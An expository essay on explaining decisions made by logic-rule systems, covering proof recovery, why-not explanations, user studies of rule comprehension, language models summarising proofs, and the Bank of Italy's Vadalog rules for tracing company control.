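Templates exist exactly when the original program can by itself reproduce each rewritten rule. To test a rewritten rule, one treats its conditions as facts and checks whether the original rules derive its head, as they do for rule 4.

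Templates fail in the other direction, from bushy proofs to left-linear ones. A bushy proof may join two long paths, but left-linear rules can add only one edge at a time, so the translation has to rearrange the whole tree. Ivliev and colleagues do this with formulas of monadic second-order logic, which can refer to nodes and sets of nodes anywhere in the recorded proof. In their example, the formulas order the edges from left to right and build the new proof in that order. If the recorded proof is a full tree, a program can carry out such a translation with very little working memory (logarithmic in the size of the proof). The method probably does not cover every rewriting.

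Ivliev and colleagues are adding such translations to Nemo, their rule engine, but have not yet measured how much time the translations add on real rule sets. They also have not yet extended the theory to negation, which the eligibility rule needs.

A recovered proof shows that the published rules lead from the recorded facts to the decision, but it doesn't describe what the engine did. A tribunal deciding whether the office followed its own policy would arguably find the proof more useful than a record of the engine's steps, though an engineer looking for a bug would want that record.

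### When the conclusion is missing

Many people who ask for an explanation want to know why something did not happen. A conclusion that the system did not derive has no proof tree to print.

MYCIN's designers handled this by listing what blocked the relevant rules. In a session that Clancey reproduces, a user asks whether the program considered steroids. MYCIN replies that rule 543 could have used this information, but that its fourth condition was already known to be false. A further question brings up the rule behind that finding, and then the doctor's own answer to question 23. The same method works for Piet, since only one rule concludes eligibility and it failed at the condition "not excluded".

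Such a list becomes unwieldy with recursive rules. A list explaining why a does not reach some point e would need an entry under rule 2 for every intermediate point Z, and many of those entries would lead to further failures. Borgwardt presents abduction and counterexamples as two alternatives from work on ontologies.

Abduction looks for statements that would have to be added to the system for a missing conclusion to follow. If T is the set of statements in the system and α the missing conclusion, an abductive hypothesis is a set of statements H such that T and H together imply α. H must not contradict T or simply restate α. If the graph contains edges from a to b, b to c and c to d, and a point e without edges, adding an edge to e from any of the other four points would make e reachable from a. If the office has lost the record of Nora's residence, the hypothesis is resident(nora), so the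 caseworker knows which document to request.

A hypothesis can satisfy the rules and still be absurd. For an applicant with an income of 21,000, a program could propose adding a second income record of 15,000. This would satisfy the low-income rule, which requires only that some recorded income be under the limit. If the office adds a constraint that each person has exactly one income figure, the hypothesis contradicts the file and is rejected. Researchers have also limited hypotheses to a chosen vocabulary, or required them to be closely connected to the missing conclusion. An office could choose a vocabulary that covers only records that sometimes go missing.

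In Piet's case no addition would help, because he meets the other conditions and the obstacle is a fact already on file, fraud_penalty(piet). In the logics that Borgwardt discusses, removing statements never creates a conclusion, so his definition only needs additions. With negation as failure, removing fraud_penalty(piet) makes Piet eligible, so a tool for the benefits office would also have to consider deletions.

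A counterexample is a situation in which every statement in the system is true but the conclusion is false. Borgwardt gives the example of a disease ontology that does not imply that neuromyelitis optica is a form of multiple sclerosis. The counterexample is a small model that satisfies every statement in the ontology and contains a case of neuromyelitis optica that is not a case of multiple sclerosis. Such models can contain many irrelevant details, so he also shows how to display only the relevant part.

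A counterexample adds little for a single decision by the benefits office because, under the closed-world assumption, Piet's file already describes the situation in which he is not eligible. Counterexamples are more useful for inspecting the rules before anyone uses them. A lawyer might ask whether every low-income resident gets the payment, and the counterexample would be an imaginary low-income resident with a fraud penalty. She can then decide whether the legislature meant to exclude that person.

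### Justifying an absence

The rule grants Nora the payment only if she is not excluded, so the decision also depends on the absence of a fact. An ordinary Datalog proof tree cannot show this condition, because there is no fact to put at the leaf. Tools for answer set programming (ASP) have had to find a way to show it. ASP is a rule language with negation as failure. Its solutions, called answer sets, are sets of conclusions that justify themselves. They are the same as the stable models in the earlier example of two payments, where Nora's case had two acceptable solutions.

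The system s(CASP) answers questions by backward chaining, and it handles "not" by constructing extra rules, known as dual rules, that state when a conclusion fails. A conclusion fails if every rule for it fails, and a rule fails if at least one of its conditions does. For the benefits program, the dual rules amount to this:

```
not excluded(X)  if  not fraud_penalty(X)

not eligible(X)  if  not resident(X)
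not eligible(X)  if  resident(X) and not low_income(X)
not eligible(X)  if  resident(X) and low_income(X) and excluded(X)
```

With these rules, the absence of an exclusion has a derivation like any other conclusion. In the notation used here, and without the system's internal names, the justification for Nora's payment looks like this:

```
eligible(nora)  because
    resident(nora)
    low_income(nora)  because
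        income(nora, 14500)
        14500 < 20000
    not excluded(nora)  because
        not fraud_penalty(nora)
```

The last line shows that the payment depends on no penalty being on file. If Piet's penalty were missing from the records, the same line would appear in his justification, and a caseworker who had reason to distrust the register would know what to check.

The dual rules also let a closed-world system prove a refusal, so "why not?" can have the same kind of answer as "why?". Piet's refusal follows from the last of the four rules, because he is a resident with a low income but is excluded by his fraud penalty.

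These justifications still require careful reading. To prove that someone does not have a low income, s(CASP) must show that no income on file is below 20,000. This is true of an applicant who earns 50,000, but also of one whose income record is missing. Rules that depend on each other's failure cause a different problem. In the example of the two payments, s(CASP) can justify payment A by the absence of payment B, and the absence of B by the presence of A. This justification is correct, but it doesn't explain why Nora got A instead of B.

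The tool xclingo instead reconstructs derivations after the solver has run. The solver, clingo, is widely used for ASP and searches for complete answer sets without keeping a derivation of each conclusion, so xclingo works from the rules and the answer set. Programmers can attach a sentence to a rule, such as "X is a resident with a low income", and xclingo assembles these sentences into an explanation. The sentences make the explanation shorter and easier to read, but its quality depends on what the programmers wrote.

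xclingo does not trace negated conditions. It treats absence as the default, which needs no cause, so its explanation of Nora's payment would mention her residence and income but not the missing penalty. That is reasonable if the register is complete. If it isn't, the explanation omits the one condition that a caseworker most needs to see. If the office paid only after the register had confirmed that there was no penalty, as in the design borrowed from the railway crossing, the confirmation would be a positive fact and xclingo would include it.

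### What a proof establishes

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from the given rules and facts. In a proof tree, each leaf must be in the database and each rule must match the facts above and below it, but neither the facts nor the rules have to be correct. MYCIN's reply "You said so" accurately showed that its information about the gram stain went back no further than the doctor's answer. If the doctor had misread the slide, the inferences from that answer would still have been valid.

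The proof that Piet is excluded has two nodes, the exclusion and the fraud penalty below it. If the penalty belongs to his namesake, the decision is wrong even though the proof is valid. The proof still narrows the dispute, because anyone who accepts the rule and the record has to accept the exclusion. Piet must therefore challenge the rule or the record, and he does not have to guess which of the many records about him led to the refusal.

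To decide such a challenge, the tribunal needs information that isn't in the proof. For a fact, it needs to know who entered it, when, and from what source. For a rule, it needs the section of the statute behind it and, where the wording is open to dispute, the reason for reading it that way. The tribunal can use the proof to find the penalty record, but has to consult the court's own register to see whose penalty it is.

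## Do people understand explanations made of rules and proofs?

The proof of Piet's exclusion is useful to him only if he, or someone helping him, can follow it. Developers often assume he can, because a rule resembles a sentence and a proof consists of small steps. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *In the Heart of the Beholder*, observe that people often portray symbolic methods as inherently more explainable than machine learning. Their experiments and those of several other groups show how hard this is to confirm.

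One difficulty is deciding what to measure. Suppose the benefits office has two versions of Piet's letter and wants to know which is better. It could ask caseworkers which one they prefer. It could test their understanding by having them apply the same rules to ten new applicants and counting the mistakes. Or it could put another man's penalty into some of the files and count how many caseworkers notice. These tests may favour different letters, since a fluent letter that caseworkers like may also discourage them from checking the file.

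In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish understanding a model from preferring it. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

### Which rules do people find convincing?

Programs that learn rules from data usually favour short ones, which tend to work better on new data. Researchers often assume that short rules are also easier for people to interpret. To test part of this assumption, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers 158 pairs of learned rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each pair had a long and a short rule that applied about equally widely. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the long one used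 its gill size, stalk surface, single ring and brown spores.

People did not favour shorter rules in any of the four subjects. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and the quality of life in cities, with rank correlations between length and plausibility of 0.37 and 0.20 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Length made no clear difference for traffic accidents and film ratings. The researchers deliberately chose subjects in which participants could not reliably tell whether a rule was true, so the 1,002 judgments measure how convincing the rules looked.

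Some people may have preferred long rules because they misread "and". In a rule, each condition added with "and" narrows the group the rule applies to. In ordinary speech, "and" can widen the group, as when someone invites friends and colleagues to a party. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes an experiment in which about a quarter of participants understood "and" in this wider sense. Someone who reads "and" this way would think a longer rule covers more cases.

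Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated their test with extra entry questions that workers could answer correctly only if they read "and" as logicians do. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for long rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. Misreading "and" is also a risk for the benefits office. A leaflet offering the payment to "residents and people with low incomes" could attract applications from anyone in either group, while "residents who have a low income" is hard to misread.

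Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases that could distort how people read rules. One is insensitivity to sample size, which they illustrate with two invented rules:

- If a film came out in 2006 and is in English, its rating is good (confidence 80%, support 10%).
- If a film came out in 2006 and its director was John Smith, its rating is good (confidence 90%, support 1%).

Confidence is how often a rule is correct when it applies, and support here is the share of all films it applies to. In a collection of 1,000 films, the English-language rule applies to 100 films and is correct for 80 of them. The John Smith rule applies to 10 and is correct for 9. If one more of his films had a bad rating, the two rules would have the same confidence. But people tend to give too much weight to the higher percentage and too little to the number of cases behind it.

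Fürnkranz and colleagues found this pattern with real film data. When they displayed both confidence and support, people tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence (a correlation of 0.24), while support had no detectable effect. In one pair, the rules had confidences of 52% and 53%, but one covered 995 films and the other 55. Kliegr and colleagues recommend presenting counts, such as "80 out of 100", because earlier research found that people make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. However, the workers in the film experiment saw counts next to the percentages and still paid no visible attention to support, so counts may not be enough. The experiment had no group that saw only percentages.

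A statutory rule needs neither figure, because it applies by law however few people it covers. The bias matters more if the office uses learned rules, for instance to choose which files to check for fraud. Other biases in the review could also affect how people read statutory rules. Readers may treat all conditions as equally important, or give more weight to a condition containing a negative word such as "fraud". Kliegr and colleagues took these effects from general psychology and say they still need to be tested on rules. They also warn that a person who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it.

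Earlier studies of length seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested people's performance and found that they answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as models grew. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) instead asked 100 students which of two models seemed more comprehensible. The students favoured larger models for employment data, a subject they probably knew, and smaller ones for data on contact lenses. A longer rule may therefore seem easier to understand but still lead people to make more mistakes.

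*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports two experiments with 40 and 220 participants. The participants had to work out the rules themselves, which is a different task from reading a written rule. Their performance depended strongly on how complex the rule was, and those who went wrong often gave similar wrong answers. If people misread written rules in equally predictable ways, an office could find the common misreadings by testing its leaflet on a few dozen people.

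### Do proofs and counterexamples help?

In four earlier studies, Borgwardt and co-authors found that people preferred short proofs to long ones, and proofs drawn as trees to proofs written as text. These preferences were stronger among participants who were better at logical reasoning, so the people who most favour proof trees may need the least help. The studies yielded few firm conclusions about participants' performance.

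Borgwardt and colleagues next studied whether people understand better why a conclusion does not follow if they see a counterexample (a situation in which the conclusion is false) or the result of abduction (statements that would make it follow). The participants, computer science students who had taken some logic, read small sets of statements about pizzas and films. For example, a list of vegetarian ingredients does not imply that a Margherita is vegetarian unless another statement rules out other ingredients. Abduction would supply that statement, while a counterexample might be a Margherita with ham.

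After each example, the students had to decide whether similar statements followed. The highest possible score was 24.

| Explanation | Participants | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 21.17 | 15 |
| Counterexample | 24 | 21.54 | 16 |
| Abduction | 21 | 20.81 | 6 |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.73), and one student's score affects the order of the means. Without the student who scored 6, the mean for abduction would be about 21.55, level with counterexamples.

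This result does not show that the explanations are useless, because the test was too easy and the study was too small. Students without any explanation already got 88% of the answers right, so even a perfect explanation could have raised their average score by less than three points (a ceiling effect). Borgwardt and colleagues had calculated that they needed 158 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but only 63 took part. On the same assumptions, that reduced the chance to roughly 40%, so the study would probably have missed a real benefit of that size.

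In a further study with a more realistic task, 18 users of the ontology editor Protégé were interviewed as they tried to repair ontologies in which an expected conclusion was missing, such as that the American Hot is a spicy pizza. They worked without help, with counterexamples, and with abduction. Sixteen preferred abduction to no help, and fifteen preferred counterexamples to no help. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, while six preferred counterexamples. Abduction has a natural advantage in this task because it proposes statements to add, which is what a repair requires. The interviews are good evidence of what these users want, but they do not show that either kind of help led to better repairs.

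Borgwardt and colleagues also asked whether a proof can be shorter for someone who already knows the subject. For example, the benefits office might want to hide the definition of "low income" when the reader is an experienced caseworker. The researchers recruited 102 people online and kept the data of 95. Each person read two proofs, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction, and clicked to open hidden steps. Before one of the proofs, each person watched a video that explained the background to about half of its steps.

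The researchers expected people to click less, finish sooner and find the proof easier after the video. None of these differences was significant, and scores on a fill-in-the-blanks test did not differ either. Follow-up sessions with seven people who knew some logic suggest why. Some had opened every step because they doubted the video. People could also pass the test by following the wording without looking at the proof, so a pass was weak evidence of understanding. The instructions also conflicted, because people had to study the proof but open steps only when necessary.

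The seven participants tended to rate the proof as easier when they had seen the video. It is still unclear whether experts can safely use shorter proofs, and their distrust of the video is a reason for caution. Fewer clicks are not necessarily an improvement, since an auditor would want caseworkers to open steps and check them.

### When a language model retells the proof

Most applicants will never read a proof tree, so an office might have a language model turn it into a letter. The reasoning is already complete and correct, so the model only has to choose what matters and put it into words. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 150 proofs about cell biology, recipes and drones. Each model had to pick up to three key steps, summarise the proof, and write a short message for a tenth-grade student, a sixth-grade student or a drone pilot.

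The researchers measured how far each chosen step was from the conclusion, on a scale from 0 at the conclusion to 1 at the deepest input. Two graduate students who did the same task chose steps from throughout the proofs, with an average depth of about 0.4, and above 0.5 for drones. Most of the models chose steps close to the conclusion, and some gave the conclusion itself as a key step. The comparison depends on what these two students considered important after an expert had given them feedback on a first batch.

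In one drone proof, damage to a rotor leads through several steps to a level 5 warning. The human-written message to the pilot was that a propeller had detached and the drone was unbalanced. One of the smaller models instead generated a message that a warning of drone damage had triggered a warning level. Piet's letter would have the same fault if it gave only his exclusion as the reason he is not eligible. That reason is true and comes just before the conclusion, but it leaves out the penalty he needs to dispute.

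Five people then rated the messages of four models and the students, with these average scores out of 5:

| Writer | Faithfulness | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.96 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.24 | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.44 | 3.46 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.54 |

Faithfulness means that the proof supports the message, and coverage means that the message includes the conclusion and at least one main reason. Llama 3.3 70B was the most faithful model but had the lowest coverage, because its messages were very short and left little room for errors or reasons. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly wrote that two classes were equivalent when the proof showed only that one was part of the other. If Piet's letter contained this mistake, he might read that fraud penalties are the only ground for exclusion, when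 the proof shows only that they are one ground.

It is less clear how much harm comes from choosing steps near the conclusion. Jobanputra and colleagues had one expert rate messages for 20 drone cases in which a model had chosen such steps. Three models scored between 2.5 and 3.8 for appropriateness, but Mistral scored above 4. The test did not include messages from the same models based on deeper steps, so it cannot isolate the effect of the choice. Mistral's result suggests that a model can choose poor steps and still write a good message. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

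In an extended abstract from 2026, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues ask whether a model needs the proof. They gave GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral either the full proof or a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows, without the intermediate steps. Seven judges compared the resulting messages in 40 cases per subject. For drones, they preferred the message based on the proof in 82.5% of cases. For biology, they preferred the message based on the statements alone in 45% of cases and the one based on the proof in 17.5%, with no clear winner in the rest. Most of the recipe comparisons were undecided.

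The examples suggest a reason. In a drone proof, the intermediate steps mention the risk of a crash, which is what matters to a pilot, while the input gives only positions and speeds. In a biology proof, the intermediate steps replace glioblastoma, a specific cancer, with the vaguer "cancer models". An office would therefore have to work out which level of the proof people need for each kind of decision. It could set that level in advance with templates, as a project connected with the Bank of Italy does.

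### Does a better-rated explanation teach people more?

The *ProofTeller* ratings measure what readers think of a message, which can be a poor guide to what they learn from it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested both in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Their program learned logical rules for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The rules select the test that splits the remaining suspect parts most evenly. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four always eliminates half, while one that splits them one and seven usually eliminates only one.

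Language models turned these rules into plain English, and other language models scored the results. The scoring models also rated the same system's explanations for two earlier tasks above the hand-written templates from those tasks. The researchers checked the top-scoring circuit explanations for errors and gave the selected ones to people.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by an expert. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

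Among the 56 people who had done well on their first circuit problem, Ai and colleagues found that the expert's short explanations led to better choices on circuits than either the examples alone or the language models' explanations. They suspect that the longer explanations overloaded people. The result needs to be repeated, because they divided the participants after the main analysis had shown nothing, and the p-values were only just below 0.05.

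People can learn from rules, though. Ai and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one where the explanation was a logic program, in which people performed better after studying a machine's explanation than after studying examples alone. They also cite their own finding that an explanation can do harm when it is more complicated than the problem. The benefits program's three rules are probably simple enough to help a new caseworker, but that is little evidence about whether a rule base of several thousand would help.

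### Catching a mistake

For accountability, the most important test is whether people notice when a decision is wrong. None of the experiments above on rules and proofs measured this directly. *ProofTeller* used only correct proofs, and the students in the pizza study judged what followed from statements they could take as given.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) shows how such a test can work, although it concerns language models' solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers planted errors in some of the step-by-step solutions and had 125 students each review ten of them in one of four formats. This design makes it possible to compare how many errors people find in each format, regardless of which one they prefer.

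A test for the benefits office would need different errors. A simple program can check every inference in a proof tree, so there is little point in asking caseworkers to do it. They have to catch the errors the program cannot, such as an income limit of 2,000 where the statute sets 20,000, or a penalty that belongs to someone else. The researchers could plant such errors in real files, give some caseworkers the proof and others only the decision, and count the errors each group finds. They would also need to count false alarms, because a caseworker who queries every file would catch every error.

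## How does a central bank use rules to trace company control?

A banking supervisor has to know who controls each bank, and a list of shareholders often gives only part of the answer. An investor can hold a small stake in her own name and a larger one through her companies, or spread a majority among relatives. Italy's central bank, the Bank of Italy, uses rules to work out who owns and controls what. It runs them in Vadalog, a Datalog-based system that Luigi Bellomarini and others developed at the Bank, the University of Oxford and TU Wien. The facts come from a knowledge graph that links people, companies and banks by their shareholdings.

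### Control in two rules

Bellomarini, Brandetti and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs & Reasoning in Concert*, start from a simple definition of control by majority. In the notation of the benefits program, it looks like this:

```
(1)  controls(X, X)  if  entity(X)
(2)  controls(X, Y)  if  controls(X, Z) and owns(Z, Y, W)
                         and the sum of W over all such Z > 0.5
```

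Under rule 1, every person and company controls itself. Under rule 2, X controls Y if the entities that X controls, including X itself, together own more than half of Y.

Suppose company A owns 60% of B and 30% of C, and B owns 25% of C. Under Rule 1, each company controls itself. Rule 2 then gives A control of B, because A owns 60% of it. No other company controls C yet, since A has only 30% and B only 25%. In the next round, A controls itself and B, and their holdings in C add up to 55%, so A controls C. Another round adds nothing, so the engine stops.

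This conclusion depends on all three shareholdings. If B sold a fifth of its stake in C, the total would fall to exactly 50% and A would lose control. The conclusion also depends on Rule 1, which looks trivial but puts A's own 30% into the same sum as B's 25%.

Sums are awkward to combine with recursion because whether A controls C depends on a sum of shareholdings, and which shareholdings count depends on which companies A controls. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger (2025), in *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System*, explain that Vadalog uses monotonic sums, which move in only one direction. The engine never removes a company from the list of those A controls, and no shareholding is negative, so A cannot lose a majority in a later round. A condition such as "less than half" would be unsafe because a later round could make it false.

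*The Vadalog System* (Bellomarini, Sallinger and Gottlob, 2018) describes how the engine keeps a running total and counts each contributor once. If it finds two figures for the same contributor, it uses the larger. This prevents double counting, but it requires each stake to be recorded as a single figure. If the database listed B's stake in C as two blocks of 12% and 13%, the total would include only the 13%, and A would appear to have 43% and no control.

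### When shareholders act together

Two shareholders with 30% each can control a bank by voting together, and rules 1 and 2 would not detect this. The Bank's 2022 provisions on the ownership of banks and other intermediaries therefore require a combined total for parties "acting in concert". In the unofficial translation by Bellomarini and colleagues, the provisions presume that these parties act in concert:

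- a) the parties to an agreement, even an invalid one
- b) a company and the people who manage or administer it
- c) a person and their spouse or partner, together with relatives and in-laws up to the second degree and the partner's children.

Suppose a manager owns 20% of a bank and the company she manages owns another 40%. Neither has a majority, but under criterion b they form one group that owns 60%.

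Nobody registers such a group, so the database has no name or number for it and the rules have to create it. For criterion b, the two central rules are these, slightly simplified:

```
(7)  inRoleGroup(X, G, V) and inRoleGroup(V, G, V), for some new G
                  if  manages(X, V)
(9)  G1 = G2      if  company(V) and inRoleGroup(V, G1, C)
                      and inRoleGroup(V, G2, C)
```

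The words "for some new G" go beyond ordinary Datalog. When rule 7 applies, the engine creates a placeholder for an unknown group and puts the manager X and the company V in it. It does this once for each manager, so a company with three managers gets three placeholders. If each manager owns 18% of a bank and the company owns none of it, the engine has three groups with 18% each. The company belongs to all three, so rule 9 merges them into one group with 54%.

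Rule 8 extends the group up a chain of managers. If a manager is itself a company, that company's managers join the group too. Criterion b mentions only a company and the people who run it, so the rule writers were already interpreting the text when they added this chain.

Rules that create new objects can make an engine run forever, and Vadalog prevents this by restricting how rules use placeholders. All the variables in a rule that may stand for a placeholder and also appear in the head must occur together in a single condition. The only variables this condition may share with the rule's other conditions are those that stand for known values. Query time then grows at most polynomially with the data. Merging placeholders could undermine this guarantee, so Vadalog supports a class of merging rules that cannot affect which other rules apply. The guarantee does not cover sums and arithmetic,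 and Bellomarini and colleagues warned in 2018 that some combinations of these extra features never terminate. The control rules do terminate, because there are only finitely many groups and companies to pair.

For criterion a, the designers allowed for secret agreements as well as official ones. The database can store the document number of an official agreement and the web address of a news report about a secret one, so an analyst can see whether a group depends on a news report. A secret agreement that nobody has reported produces no group. For criterion c, the database stores only couples and parent-child links. The rules derive the rest, for example that a parent's parent is a relative and that two people with the same parent are siblings.

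### Choices the text left open

The provisions also state that criteria a and b "shall also be considered jointly". Bellomarini and colleagues point out that this wording is ambiguous. In one of their examples, two people manage company C1. C1 has an agreement with C2 and C3, and C3 has a separate agreement with C4. The rule writers decided to combine exactly one agreement with one company's managers, if the two groups share a member. The joint group then contains the two managers, C1, C2 and C3, but not C4.

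On a broader reading, any number of agreements and management roles could form a chain, so C4 would join the group through C3. If the smaller group owned 45% of a bank and C4 owned 10%, the bank would have a controlling group only on the broader reading. Bellomarini and colleagues say the broader reading is computable but can produce unintended patterns.

They are open about this choice but do not say whether the Bank's lawyers confirmed it. They also write that the resulting groups "correspond exactly" to those in legal interpretations, which is true only if lawyers share their reading.

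The rules reflect another choice, made without comment. In the translation, the limit of the second degree could apply to all relatives or only to collateral ones, such as siblings. The rules apply it to all relatives, so they include grandparents but leave out great-grandparents.

The provisions also let people rebut the presumption, which holds only "unless proven otherwise", but none of the published rules has a condition for this. The rules would still group two brothers together after they had proved to the Bank that they vote independently, and an analyst would have to correct the result by hand. The rule writers could add a condition such as "and not rebutted", but the Bank would then need a reliable record of successful rebuttals.

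### Do the published rules find every case?

Anyone can test the published rules on small examples, and some of the results are surprising. Here are the rules for official agreements, again slightly simplified:

```
(3)  inAgreementGroup(S, G, A), for some new G
                  if  S takes part in agreement A
(5)  G1 = G2      if  inAgreementGroup(P, G1, A)
                      and inAgreementGroup(P, G2, A)
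```

If two shareholders with 30% each sign an agreement to vote together, rule 3 creates a separate group for each of them. Rule 5 merges two groups only if the same person P belongs to both, and neither shareholder does. The groups therefore stay at 30% each, and the rules fail to detect the most obvious case of concerted control. The role groups avoid this problem because the company is a member of every group. For agreements, rule 5 should refer to two different people, as the published rule for joint groups does.

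Rule 4, for secret agreements, almost certainly contains a misprint, because it uses one variable for the agreement and another for what the person takes part in. Taken literally, it would put anyone who had signed any agreement into a group for every secret one. The error may well be only in the paper and not in the Bank's software.

The rules that compute a group's control raise a more serious question:

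```
(25)  groupControls(G, Y)  if  inConcertGroup(P, G) and owns(P, Y, W)
                               and the sum of W > 0.5
(26)  groupControls(G, Y)  if  groupControls(G, Z) and owns(Z, Y, W)
                               and the sum of W > 0.5
```

Rule 25 adds up what the group's members own directly, and rule 26 adds up what the companies under its control own. Suppose a group replaces company A in the first example. Its members together own 60% of B and 30% of C, and B owns 25% of C. Rule 25 gives the group control of B, but for C the sum is only 30% under rule 25 and 25% under rule 26. Neither sum exceeds half, so the group does not control C, although a single owner with the same holdings would.

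On a plain reading, the published rules do not add members' direct holdings to those of the companies the group controls. Bellomarini and colleagues evidently intend the rules to combine these holdings, because in their explanation of a diagram, a group gains control of a company through the joint shares of two members and a company the group already controls.

Rules 1 and 2 avoid the gap because each entity controls itself, whereas a group does not control its members. Other published versions of company control differ on the same point. The two-rule example in the 2018 Vadalog paper has one rule for direct majorities and another that adds up only the holdings of controlled companies. Baldazzi and colleagues use three rules, which first collect direct and indirect holdings in one relation and then add them up. With the figures above, the four programs give these results:

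| Program | Holdings in C that it adds together | Control of C? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 2 | 30% + 25% = 55% | Yes |
| Three-rule version | 30% + 25% = 55% | Yes |
| Two-rule version of 2018 | 25% | No |
| Group rules 25 and 26 | 30% and 25%, separately | No |

The last row depends on how Vadalog computes sums. If rules 25 and 26 shared one running total for each group and company, the engine would reach 55% and find the control. The 2018 paper defines a sum for one rule at a time, which suggests separate totals but does not settle this. Bellomarini and colleagues' pseudocode for the two rules also suggests separate totals, since it compares each sum with 50% before combining the results. The pseudocode may also miss other cases, because each pass uses only the companies found in the previous pass and so would not add the holdings of two companies that came under control in different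 passes.

The approach of the three-rule version would remove the doubt:

```
groupHolds(G, Z, Y, W)  if  inConcertGroup(Z, G) and owns(Z, Y, W)
groupHolds(G, Z, Y, W)  if  groupControls(G, Z) and owns(Z, Y, W)
groupControls(G, Y)     if  groupHolds(G, Z, Y, W)
                            and the sum of W over all such Z > 0.5
```

The first two rules put all the relevant holdings in one place, and the third adds them up, counting each owner Z once.

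Because the rules are explicit, an outsider can find such a gap with pencil and paper, but only someone with access to the Bank's software can check whether it has the same gap. A group that reaches the threshold has to notify the supervisor and seek authorisation. If the software has the gap, a group that the rules miss would trigger neither duty, and there would be no proof tree to examine.

### Running times and production use

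Bellomarini and colleagues tested part of the program on the Bank's supervision graph, with 182 million nodes and more than 130 million ownership and management links. They ran it on four machines' worth of distributed processes, each with 30 GiB of memory, and averaged three runs. The engine found more than 5,000 role groups and more than 2.2 million cases of a group controlling a company. Both tasks consistently took less than 25 minutes. Adding processor cores reduced the time proportionally up to 16 cores per process, after which performance got worse, probably because of the overhead of moving data.

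These results show that the computation is feasible, but not that its answers are right, because the researchers did not compare the groups with any that supervisors had identified by hand. They also timed only the rules for role groups and group control, so the test could not have exposed the problem with agreements. The totals also need explaining, because if all 2.2 million cases involved the 5,000 role groups, each group would control about 440 companies on average, which seems high.

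The paper describes concerted control as an industrial use case but does not state that the Bank uses these particular rules in its daily work. The clearest evidence of production use is for a related measure, integrated ownership. *Datalog-based Reasoning for Banking Supervision* (Bellomarini, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) presents Kg4Vig, a supervision platform that the Bank has in production and uses to calculate this measure for its analysts.

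Integrated ownership is the total share of one company that another owns, directly and through intermediaries. A direct holding counts in full, and an indirect one counts as the product of the shares along the chain. In the first example, A's integrated ownership of C is 30% + (60% × 25%) = 45%. A controls 55% of the votes in C with an economic stake of 45%, and a supervisor may need to know both figures.

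Circular holdings make the calculation harder. In one of the paper's examples, a owns 30% of b, b owns all of c, and c owns the other 70% of b. Each trip around the circle adds another, smaller amount to a's share of b:

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7² + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7) = 1

So a is the ultimate owner of all of b, because b's own subsidiary holds the rest. For a whole network, with W as the table of direct shares and I as the identity matrix, the integrated ownership of every company in every other is:

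(diag((I − W)⁻¹))⁻¹ (I − W)⁻¹ W

The part (I − W)⁻¹ W adds up ownership chains of every length, and the factor in front removes those that return to the original owner along the way. Inverting a matrix for 182 million nodes would take more memory than the Bank's machines have, so Kg4Vig applies the formula only within clusters of companies that own each other in circles. There are about 64,000 such clusters. The largest has about 1,000 members, and the others have fewer than 50 each. Six Vadalog rules then combine the results across clusters. The whole calculation takes about three hours.

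Analysts can expand an ownership chain on screen one step at a time, with solid lines for recorded links and dashed lines for derived ones. The developers learned that supervisors wanted an application in their own business language rather than a general-purpose display. The rule-based explanation covers the links between clusters. Within a cluster, the figure comes from matrix algebra, so an expert can recompute it, but it has no proof tree.

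Vadalog also has users outside the Bank. In 2018, Bellomarini and colleagues reported that industrial partners in finance, security and media intelligence were using it. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) applied Vadalog to another ownership question, the use of "golden powers", which allow a government to intervene in takeovers of strategically important companies.

### Explanations from templates

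The Bank's experts can read Vadalog rules, but many of the people who need the results cannot. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (2024), which describes a demonstration by the system's developers, acknowledges that querying a logic system is "unfriendly to nonspecialists". The developers first tried to solve this with language models. In *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (2024), Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues use Vadalog's record of which facts each rule combined to reach a conclusion. Their program uses a glossary of business terms to turn this record into plain sentences, and a version of Llama 2 makes the text more fluent.

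In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2024) describe a program that analyses the rules before it receives any data and identifies a finite set of patterns in which rules can feed into each other. When the engine reaches a conclusion, the program matches the proof to these patterns and fills each matching pattern's template with facts from the proof.

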